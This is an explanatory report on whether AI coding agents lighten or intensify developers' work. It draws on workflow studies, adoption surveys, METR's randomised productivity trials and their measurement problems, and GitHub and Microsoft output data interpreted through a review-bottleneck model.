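# Do AI coding agents intensify or lighten developers' work?

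## What does it mean for an AI coding agent to lighten or intensify work?

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a software task over many steps. A developer describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and revises its edits if the tests fail. These agents spread from early 2025, and by mid-2026 most professional developers used one every week. Agents now do much of the typing, and many developers report that their days have become easier, but others report that they finish more and are exhausted before lunch.

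Part of this disagreement is about what counts as less work. It could mean finishing a task sooner, working fewer hours a week, having fewer things to keep in mind or getting less tired each hour. An agent can improve one of these while making another worse, so it helps to start with what the work consists of.

### One change, written by hand

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers filter their past orders by date. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how such a change is usually made. Someone enters the task in an issue tracker, a shared list of things to build or fix, and colleagues discuss what they want. A developer takes the task and opens a branch, a separate version of the code where her edits affect nobody else. She finds the right files, writes the filter, tests it, and records her edits as commits, labelled bundles that she can later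 undo.

Then she submits a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code base. A colleague does a code review, reading the proposal to decide whether to accept, return or reject it. The colleague might find that the filter breaks when the start date falls after the end date, and return the request for her to fix. Once the request is acceptable, someone merges it, or accepts it into the code base. If she merges her own request, it is called a self-merge. Later the team packages the change with others into a release, the numbered version that customers receive.

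Writing code is a fairly small part of developers' work. Atlassian, which sells project-management software, put it at 16% of their time in 2025, or about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. An agent can save more time than that, because it also searches files and runs tests, but the low figure is a reason not to equate code written with work done.

### Autocomplete, and two ways of using an agent

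AI tools differ in how much of this route they take over. Autocomplete, which became popular with GitHub Copilot in 2022, suggests the next lines while the developer types, so she works faster but is still the author of every file.

An agent that works alongside the developer takes a whole instruction ("add a date filter to the orders page") and edits several files while she watches, approves its edits and puts together the pull request. An agent that works alone does more of the work. With the one GitHub launched in May 2025, the developer assigns an issue to the agent much as she would to a colleague, and the agent works on a remote machine and returns a draft pull request. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, neither kind of agent helps assemble the release.

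The same paper notes that the two kinds of agent are becoming harder to tell apart. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two of the most popular agents, can work either way, so the difference lies mostly in how closely a person supervises them. This seems to depend more on the developer than on the activity. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 agent users how much autonomy they gave their agents in each of eleven activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Two people using the same agent for the same kind of task may therefore have rather different jobs, and an average effect of agents on workload combines the two.

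### The same change, delegated

The developer might now hand the date filter to an agent. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers delegating tasks from their own projects to agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to diagram the steps. The researchers identified seven human activities: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand and updating the agent's standing instructions.

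Before any of these, developers must decide whether to delegate at all, a choice they didn't have when people wrote everything themselves. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers said they skip the agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they skip it when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than the task.

A developer who delegates a task to an agent has to specify what she wants. One of Park's participants usually writes down the situation, the criteria for success and the things to watch out for. A developer working by hand can keep much of this in her head and settle the details as she types. An agent guesses at whatever she leaves out, so several participants revised the plan repeatedly before any code was written, sometimes using a second AI system to critique it.

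While the agent runs, she can watch it or do something else. One participant planned the next task; another watched YouTube. What a developer can do in that time depends on how long the run takes. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small tasks when the code was part of a live commercial product, and one of them said a typical run took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Runs of 15 to 25 minutes occurred with prototypes and among the most advanced users. A minute is too short to start other work properly, but twenty minutes is long enough to start a second agent on another task, which is how one person comes to have several changes in progress at once. Park and colleagues quote a Reddit user who left agents working for days.

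While a developer waits, the agent may interrupt to ask for permission to run a command or what an instruction meant. Developers want some of these interruptions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Developers also interrupt the agent, most often (65%) because it has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way.

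When the agent finishes, the developer reads the code, runs the tests and tries the filter. One participant in the study by Park and colleagues was looking for "the gap between my intent and the result", which no plan could rule out in advance. If the developer finds a gap, she either explains the problem to the agent and waits again, or fixes the code herself because that is quicker. Either way, she then reads the code again. At the end she may add what she has learned to a file of instructions that the agent will load next time.

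The pull request then goes to her colleague, and code review, merging and release follow as before. She no longer has to type the code or do much of the searching and routine testing, and an agent that works alone also prepares the commits and the pull request. She still decides what to build, and her colleague still reviews the code. But she now has to write a detailed specification, wait for the agent, answer its questions and correct its work. Above all, she has to read the filter's code carefully before her colleague does, because she doesn't know it as she did when she wrote it by hand.

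Park and colleagues did not measure how many minutes each activity takes, and 40-minute tasks that participants could show to strangers are probably simpler than much paid work. The researchers also studied Reddit discussions, and in the first 30 threads they marked 366 passages about reviewing and 40 about fixing code by hand. These counts are weak evidence of where the time goes, because they measure what people write about and the researchers picked threads with a lot of talk about supervision. The counts do fit what engineers said in interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents. One engineer said that writing code had become effortless, that reviewing it took a lot of effort, and that "the effort point changed".

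### How many developers use agents

As recently as December 2025, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* described experienced developers who ran agents on only a few tasks at a time and did not use them for core business logic. The study included 13 field observations and a survey of 99 people. Agent use has grown quickly since that year's surveys.

The highest figure comes from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which found that 90% of professional developers used a coding agent at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% did so daily. JetBrains makes programming tools, including agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it surveyed more than 15,000 people and reweighted the answers to correct for region, employment status, familiarity with its own products and other factors.

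Surveys by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow also show agent use rising, but at lower levels. Stack Overflow (2026) found that daily use of agents at work rose from 14% of respondents in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, and use at any frequency from 31% to 59%. In the autumn, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reported that 66% of AI users worked with coding agents. These figures are below JetBrains' 90% partly because JetBrains counted only people who program for a living, whereas the April survey also included students and academic researchers. Stack Overflow's respondents are also not a random sample. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), they chose to take part and mostly heard of the survey through the site itself.

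Developers can use an agent every week and still write a good deal of code by hand. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), drawn from the same survey, developers estimated that agents wrote about 47% of their code outright, and that they wrote 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% with none. (The sum exceeds 100% because people answered in ranges.) Only about 22% left more than four-fifths of their code to agents. The typical developer in 2026 therefore does both jobs described above, often on the same day.

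### The parts of workload

Workload is the total demand of a job, including hours, effort per hour, scope, and mental strain. Effort per hour is how hard a person works in that time, including whether they get pauses or easy stretches between difficult ones. Scope is how many tasks, and how many kinds of task, a person handles at once. Mental strain depends on cognitive load, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Work intensification is a rise in effort per hour or in the number of tasks handled at once, whether or not hours increase.

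For the hours there is an identity, true by definition:

total hours = number of changes × hours per change

Suppose a change takes 4 hours by hand, so ten changes fill a 40-hour week, and agents cut the time per change to 2.5 hours. In the table, checking takes 1 of the 4 hours by hand and 1.5 of the 2.5 hours with an agent. These checking times are invented but plausible.

| Week | Changes | Hours per change | Total hours | Hours spent checking |
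|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| With agents, same output | 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 15 |
| With agents, same hours | 16 | 2.5 | 40 | 24 |
| With agents, double output | 20 | 2.5 | 50 | 30 |

The saving per change is the same in the last three rows, but the week lasts 25, 40 or 50 hours depending on the number of changes. If agents cut the time per change by a fraction *s*, total hours fall only if the number of changes grows by less than *s*/(1 − *s*). Here *s* is 0.375, so the threshold is 60% more changes. If agents halved the time per change, the threshold would be 100% more.

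Time saved per task therefore does not determine whether agents lighten or intensify work. Controlled trials, such as those of the AI evaluation group METR, measure hours per change. The number of changes depends on output expectations, meaning how much work managers, colleagues or developers themselves treat as normal for one person.

The identity also doesn't measure how tiring the work is. In the 16-change week, the developer's total hours are unchanged, but she writes 16 specifications instead of making ten changes by hand, and on these numbers she spends 24 hours checking instead of ten. Whether that is harder depends on how tiring checking is compared with writing. If she runs several agents at once, her hours per change fall further, because each hour serves several changes, while her scope grows. The identity also covers only one person, so it omits the extra time her colleague spends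 reviewing 16 pull requests instead of ten.

### Three answers

Some developers say agents intensify their work. Simon Willison, co-creator of the web framework Django, describes the effect: "I am getting more time, but I am exhausted." *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Desikan, 2026) reports that he can run four agents on four problems and is worn out by about eleven in the morning. Engineers whom Atlassian interviewed in early 2026 described a milder effect, saying that faster work had led to more projects at once, not shorter days. Atlassian's sample was small and Willison sets his own hours, so neither account shows how common the experience is.

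In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload, and 72% that agents had reduced the mental effort of their tasks. These are people's own impressions, and the survey included only current users, so it missed anyone who had tried agents and given up. Half of all respondents both agreed that their workload had fallen and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

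The remaining answer is that agents move work from writing to checking and from some people to others. Demirer and colleagues argue that human stages such as review limit the gains from faster coding. In their model, an agent's output has no value until a person has reviewed it, unless automation is complete. Desikan argues that the effect depends on an engineer's position in the profession. Senior engineers can choose what to delegate, while a junior engineer quoted in the essay passes a manager's instructions on to the agent and feels like "basically a proxy to Claude Code". If this answer is right, a team's total hours could fall while the people reviewing its pull requests work more hours, and a survey of only the people delegating would miss that increase.

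## Do coding agents make individual tasks faster?

Coding agents probably do make individual tasks faster now, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. In the best-known experiment, from early 2025, AI tools made experienced developers about a fifth slower. Later studies suggest that agents save time, but developers have grown so unwilling to work without them that researchers now struggle to make a fair comparison.

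### The early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), METR studied how AI affects experts doing their own work. It recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the project had more than a million lines of code.

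Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Developers could use any AI tool, or none, on tasks where AI was allowed, but could not use even AI autocomplete on the others. One task was to fix a text-processing tool that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. AI was forbidden for this task, and the fix took 24 minutes.

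Developers defined their tasks before the coin toss, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the same work into more pieces. Studies that count commits or pull requests are vulnerable to this problem.

Developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in chat and an agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They used Cursor's agent on only 55% of the AI-allowed tasks, so this was a trial of early-2025 AI tools in general and only partly of coding agents.

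The researchers wanted the percentage change in time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The raw averages gave 34% more time with AI. Part of that was bad luck in the draw, since the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β·AI + δ·log *F* + error

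where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The coefficient β then compares tasks that looked equally long in advance. A β of 0.174 would mean 19% more time, because *e* to the power 0.174 is 1.19.

The 95% confidence interval for the measured 19% slowdown, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, ran from +2% to +39%. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown, but a slowdown too small to notice would also fit the data.

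### What the developers believed

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. On average, a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but developers thought it had taken 48.

This is the perception gap, the difference between how much time people believe AI saves them and how much it measurably saves. Outsiders' predictions were no more accurate. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts whom Becker and colleagues asked expected AI to cut the time by an average of 39% and 38%, respectively.

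The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without).

Results from sixteen people using early tools can't establish how large the gap is today, but the gap is a good reason not to infer time savings from developers' impressions. Some of the developers who told Wu and colleagues that agents had reduced their workload may have been spending just as long on their work.

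### Where the time went

Most of the developers' screens were recorded as they worked, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of video by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. Dropping faulty recordings left 84 hours covering 74 tasks.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, which would come to roughly nine minutes of a 71-minute task. They also had to write prompts, and they were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. One developer spent the waits on Twitter, while another never waited more than about 20 seconds.

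Developers spent much of their reviewing on code they then rejected. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and had often read, tested or tried to fix a suggestion before rejecting it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw everything away and did it by hand. Accepted code also took work, as 75% of developers said they read every line of it and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

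### Why AI slowed them down

A slowdown is surprising because developers who could use AI could also choose not to. If they had known it was slowing them down, they could have stopped using it, and the effect would have been around zero. Becker and colleagues therefore count over-optimism as a likely cause, with developers continuing to use the tools because they thought they were saving time.

The researchers examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: over-optimism, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the AI's unreliability, and the unwritten knowledge it lacked.

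AI has less to contribute when developers already know the work well. It slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they rated themselves expert in. On unfamiliar tasks it could be very useful. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain steps such as a commit, estimated that AI had saved three hours. Experienced developers also have unwritten knowledge that the model lacks. A maintainer may know that a strange-looking line must stay because old data depends on it, and explaining every such line to a model takes a long time.

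METR also tested what agents could do alone on some of these projects. They often got the core function right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimated that agents' pull requests that passed the human-written tests would still need an average of 26 minutes of repair before they could be merged. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours (78 minutes) to do the same work from scratch. The potential saving was therefore 52 minutes, minus any time the developer spent specifying the task, waiting, or doing anything else the estimate leaves out. So even then, agents could save time, depending on how developers used them.

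The problem persisted a year later. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half the test-passing pull requests that recent agents wrote for a standard benchmark.

For ten of the 21 causes the evidence was mixed or missing. Several of these bear on how to read the result:

- Developers may have done more within each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, which would mean that the trial overstated the slowdown. But the difference could be chance (p = 0.16), more code isn't necessarily more function, and developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the rest.
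- Practice may help. At first the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. Then a second developer reported having had over 100 hours, and had been slower with AI. With both in the group, the speedup was roughly zero.
- Developers may have traded speed for ease. One said that work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor.

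The researchers found evidence against the remaining six causes, including an unfamiliar editor, cheating and the choice of statistical method. For example, developers who used comparable editors with and without AI were 24% slower with AI. Self-reported times also appeared reliable, despite the perception gap. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' reports.

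The evidence for the overall slowdown is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. The 246 tasks are too few to divide into many groups, so it is still unclear which cause mattered most.

That result contradicted most earlier experiments, probably in large part because the settings differed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran three field experiments with software developers, before agents were common, and found that those with AI completed 26% more pull requests. If hours stayed the same, that would mean about 21% less time per request (1 − 1/1.26), but developers might also have worked longer or made each request smaller. Becker and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments that measured time and found speedups of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks. The 56% came from writing a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles many examples in a model's training data.

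The tools also changed quickly. One developer in the study, who works on the code of the discussion site LessWrong, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that models had become much more capable since February 2025, and wasn't sure whether they had used agents at all at the start. They had also been "lazy about" writing stored instructions that would have avoided some of the trouble. The 19% is best treated as a historical figure for experts working in large, familiar projects with tools that have since been replaced.

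### The follow-up, and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with the same coin toss for each task. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong with it. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones.

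METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so either group's result on its own is consistent with AI having no effect. The returning developers' estimate differs greatly from the earlier 19% increase, which suggests that something had changed, though only ten of the original 16 took part.

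METR does not trust these numbers as a measure of current tools, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

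Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and that an agent would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. Over all ten, the agent cuts the work from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the four tasks where the agent helps most, a perfectly run trial will report a saving of 10%. (The numbers are invented.)

The trial had other problems, and they don't all point the same way:

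| Problem | Measured saving is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keen AI users refused to take part | Too small | The people who expected to gain most are missing |
| Developers withheld tasks | Too small | The tasks on which they expected to gain most are missing |
| METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too small | Fewer people accept working by hand for less money |
| Some developers didn't finish tasks after drawing "no AI" | Probably too small | If they dropped the slowest tasks, work by hand looks quicker than it is |
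| Developers did other work while agents ran | Too small or too large | It depends on how they divided the time between tasks |
| Finished work differed in quality | Too small or too large | Extra tests take time and add value, while careless code saves time at a cost |

Agents make task time hard to measure in a way autocomplete didn't, because developers can work on something else while an agent runs. Suppose an agent works on one task for 20 minutes and the developer spends 15 of those minutes on another. Counting all 20 minutes toward the first task makes the agent look slow, but counting only the five minutes she was paying attention makes it look too fast if the time she took to get back into the task is left out.

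METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, though it notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias. The argument for a larger saving assumes that AI would have saved the most time on the withheld tasks, but the evidence for this is developers' expectations, which the first trial found to be wrong.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, offers some support for METR's assumption. It found a 6% speedup across the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. Developers' forecasts therefore seemed somewhat informative about where AI helps. However, TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying others, partly because it gave a bigger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty in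 these figures.

TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing work, assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were absent and that the absent ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data. The developer who gained most had a speedup of about 25%. Blending such cases with the observed average gave a speedup of around 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect and does not offer the result as a best guess, but it shows that selection could turn a true saving of 20% into a measured saving of 6%. The true saving could be larger still, because a task that takes two hours instead of 20 may be unlike any in the sample.

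METR thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. That seems right. The follow-up makes it hard to keep citing the 19% slowdown as a fact about current agents, but it doesn't provide a number to replace it.

### Comparing one model with another

If people won't work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and vary how good it is. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further.

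People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight hours, a speedup of 1.8 times.

This design avoids the worst problems of the follow-up. Nobody has to give up AI, so keen users have less reason to stay away, and the researchers choose the task, so participants can't withhold it. But the pilot compares two models and doesn't include work by hand, so it can't establish how much time Fable 5 saves over working without AI. That saving is larger than 45% if Opus 4.6 already saved time on this task, and smaller if Opus 4.6 slowed people down.

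The task also suited an agent unusually well, because a script's running time is a single number and the agent can measure each attempt and try again. The date filter in the online shop has no such score, so someone has to decide whether it does what customers need. The 1.8 is therefore good evidence that a better model can save a lot of human time on a task with a clear target, but weaker evidence that it can do so in a developer's ordinary week.

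### Estimating the saving from transcripts

A cheaper method is to look at what people have already done with agents and estimate how long it would have taken without them. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code, which seven members of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. The time saving is a ratio:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI

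The numerator of the ratio is an estimate of how long an experienced engineer with full knowledge of the project would have needed for the successful work. An AI judge made this estimate from a shortened transcript, excluding failed attempts and agent setup. The denominator is the total time in the day's ten-minute windows during which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person typed to several agents in it.

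The factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13, which would mean their tasks took between a third and 92% less time. METR treats the factors as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff had become, and there are several reasons to expect the true gain to be well below them.

Speedups on individual tasks can overstate the overall speedup, partly because people give agents the tasks that suit agents. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. In eight hours, the researcher does work that used to take 20, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times, not four.

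Another is that people use agents for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR looked at eight pull requests from one staff member and found that about three and a half were work of this kind, making up 47% of the estimated time without AI. Epoch AI, a research group that has made similar estimates from agents' output, likewise calls its figures an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

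The judge's estimates seem to have been too high. METR compared them with 34 human estimates and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually higher. Several staff members also estimated each day how much faster they had been, and every estimate was below the speedup that the analysis had calculated for them. In the first trial, by contrast, people's own estimates were far too optimistic. The staff may have become more realistic, or the calculated speedups may have been even more inflated than their impressions.

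The ratio's denominator also undercounts time spent reading. If a developer spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing to it, most of that time isn't counted. The more carefully someone reads, the more the factor exaggerates the time saved.

The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR can't say whether running more agents caused the bigger saving, and some of the extra work may have had little value. But METR fairly criticizes its own first trial for measuring tasks one at a time, which may have understated how much agents help someone who runs several at once.

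### From time per task to workload

METR estimates a time saving of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits. By the identity given earlier, an 18% saving reduces total hours only if the number of changes grows by less than 22%. For a 4% saving, the limit is about 4%, or one extra change for every 24. Developers could easily make enough extra changes to cancel savings of this size. Recent evidence is consistent with agents now saving half the time on a typical task, but doesn't establish it. If they do, the number of changes could double without increasing total hours.

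When researchers randomly assign each task to be done with or without AI, they fix the list of tasks beforehand. This makes the comparison of times fair, but it also means the experiment can't measure how many changes developers will make. It therefore can't test the complaint of many developers that they now have more tasks to do.

Speedups on new tasks are also hard to interpret because they don't necessarily reduce work. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR separates the speedup on old tasks from the speedup on new ones and from the gain in value. METR (2026) also distinguished speed from value in a survey of technical workers. An internal dashboard might take ten hours to build by hand and one hour with an agent, a tenfold speedup. But if nobody would have built it by hand, the agent has saved no time, and building it adds an hour to the developer's week, even if the dashboard is worth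 having.

The first trial also left out reviewers' time, so it would have counted a tool as a success even if it saved the developer ten minutes but added fifteen to a colleague's review. The trial did include the time developers spent on a change after review, which averaged 15 minutes when they had AI and 9 minutes when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

The developers in the first trial took longer with AI, but they typed less and sat idle more, and some found the work easier. For them, AI may have made the task both longer and lighter. The reverse is just as possible with faster agents, since a developer could finish in half the time but concentrate throughout, perhaps without noticing the strain. Task time alone can't distinguish these cases, and the developers' own impressions of time were wrong by about 40 percentage points the one time METR could check them properly.

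## Where does the time saved in writing code go?

Much of the time that AI saves in writing code seems to go into producing more code. Developers who adopt agents submit many more pull requests but publish only slightly more releases. Some of the time probably also goes into reviewing code, fixing it, and doing projects that nobody would have done by hand, though no study has tracked where the saved hours go.

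### From lines of code to releases

The broadest evidence comes from Demirer and colleagues, who studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for hosting shared code. They combined public records of the developers' activity with internal Microsoft data on who used GitHub Copilot and when. Microsoft owns GitHub, and the researchers disclose that at least one of them has other relationships that could bear on the research.

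To estimate a tool's effect, the researchers compared each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier. Suppose a developer started using Claude Code on 10 June 2025. Her match would be someone who never adopted it, had committed code about as often in the preceding weeks, and opened a pull request on 10 June 2024. The pull request matters because people often try new tools when they are busy, and a busy spell could otherwise look like an effect of the tool. The researchers went back a year because many developers in 2025 were probably using AI without leaving a public trace.

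They then measured each person's output against that person's own earlier average:

effect = (adopter's output after ÷ adopter's average before) − (match's output after ÷ match's average before)

If the adopter goes from 4 to 8 commits a week while her match goes from 4 to 5, the effect is 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, or 75%. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting was over.

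Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Autocomplete raised them by 228%, 11% and 10%. Agents that work alone submitted pull requests equal to 72% of the developer's earlier number, a figure that counts only what the agents themselves submitted. Adding the effects of all three kinds of tool gives about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases.

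Busy spells don't seem to explain much of the 109% rise in commits with agents. The researchers ran the same comparison for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with no AI features, and found no lasting effect on commits. For Docker, a tool for packaging software, they found a lasting rise of 23%. Docker may make people more productive, but even if busy spells caused all of that 23%, they would account for only about a fifth of the rise with agents.

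However, these figures average each developer's percentage change, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. Commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The figure for releases covers only people who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. Releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but the estimates for Codex and for GitHub's agent in the code editor were close to zero.

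### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because every stage after writing code still needs people. In their model, work moves from lines of code to files, commits and eventually releases, and each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort.

How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and review, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for a shortage of reviewers. If it is below 1, the two are complements, so more of one adds little without more of the other. At zero, a team needs them in fixed proportions, and extra code alone adds nothing. The researchers estimate the elasticity at 0.25.

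A simplified example with one stage and equal weights illustrates what that number implies. Let *x* be AI-assisted output, *h* the human effort that comes after it, and *y* the finished output:

*y* = (0.5*x*⁻³ + 0.5*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Both inputs start at 1, so *y* does too.

| AI-assisted output (*x*) | Human effort downstream (*h*) | Finished output (*y*) |
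|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 1.59 | 2 |

If human effort stays the same, doubling AI-assisted output raises finished output by about 21%, and no amount of AI-assisted output can raise it by more than 26%. With eight times as much AI-assisted output, doubling finished output still takes about 59% more human effort, and any further increase in AI-assisted output would barely reduce that.

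Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything that came after. To ship twice as much, she would need about 32 hours for the later work. If directing her agents took eight hours, she would still work a 40-hour week, but 12 hours of writing would be replaced by 12 hours of reviewing, testing and coordinating. If directing them took 15 hours, she would work 47. In this model, developers can't turn faster writing into much more finished software unless someone puts more time into the later stages, but they don't necessarily work longer hours.

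The full model has five of these stages in a row and gives the previous stage's output a weight of about 0.75 instead of 0.5. If that output grows by a factor of *A*, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(0.75*A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The table starts from the measured rise in lines of code and applies this formula once per stage.

| Increase in | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Agents alongside, measured | Agents alongside, model |
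|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (start) | 741% | (start) |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

The good fit for autocomplete is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose its two parameters to fit those measurements. The agent columns are more informative. The model predicts that pull requests would have risen by about 20% if agents only sped up writing code, but they rose by 65%. This suggests that agents also help with later stages, such as putting together the pull request. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving toward the end of the process and that the gap between code and releases may narrow as the tools improve.

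### What the output figures leave out

Part of the 741% increase in lines of code is probably padding, because agents tend to write wordier code than people do. But wordiness can't explain why releases grew less than pull requests. The gains also shrank with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

Counting releases, by contrast, can underestimate output. A company that updates its website every two weeks will publish 26 releases a year whether each contains three changes or ten. Some of the missing output may therefore be in larger releases, in which case the 20% understates how much more software reached customers.

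The model also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Developers can move time from writing code to reviewing it, and we would need to know how much time they move to explain where the saved time goes. The researchers didn't measure this, and they describe their parameters as suggestive.

Most importantly, the study measured output, not workload, and has no data on hours. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) nevertheless cites the gap between 741% and 20% as evidence that AI is making developers busier. If developers opened 65% more pull requests in the same number of hours, each took 39% less time, but if they worked 65% longer, the agents saved no time per request. Developers could even have produced the same increase while working fewer hours than before.

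### Output at Microsoft

Two studies done inside Microsoft come closer to ordinary paid work, and one of them measures time. Microsoft employees wrote both, and the company sells Copilot.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. Developers run these agents from a terminal, a window for typing commands. For engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January, the researchers estimated how many pull requests they would have merged without it, based on the output of engineers who never used either. Adopters merged 24% more than this estimate over the next four months, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and, as expected, found no effect.

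If adopters' hours stayed the same, 24% more merged pull requests would mean about 19% less time on each. The 24% gain is much smaller than the 65% gain on GitHub, but the two studies differ in several ways. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is what command-line agents added to existing AI tools. The Microsoft study counted only merged pull requests, whereas Demirer and colleagues counted all those created. The Microsoft study also excluded engineers who had merged fewer than two pull requests in the four weeks before the rollout, and on GitHub the least active developers had the largest percentage gains.

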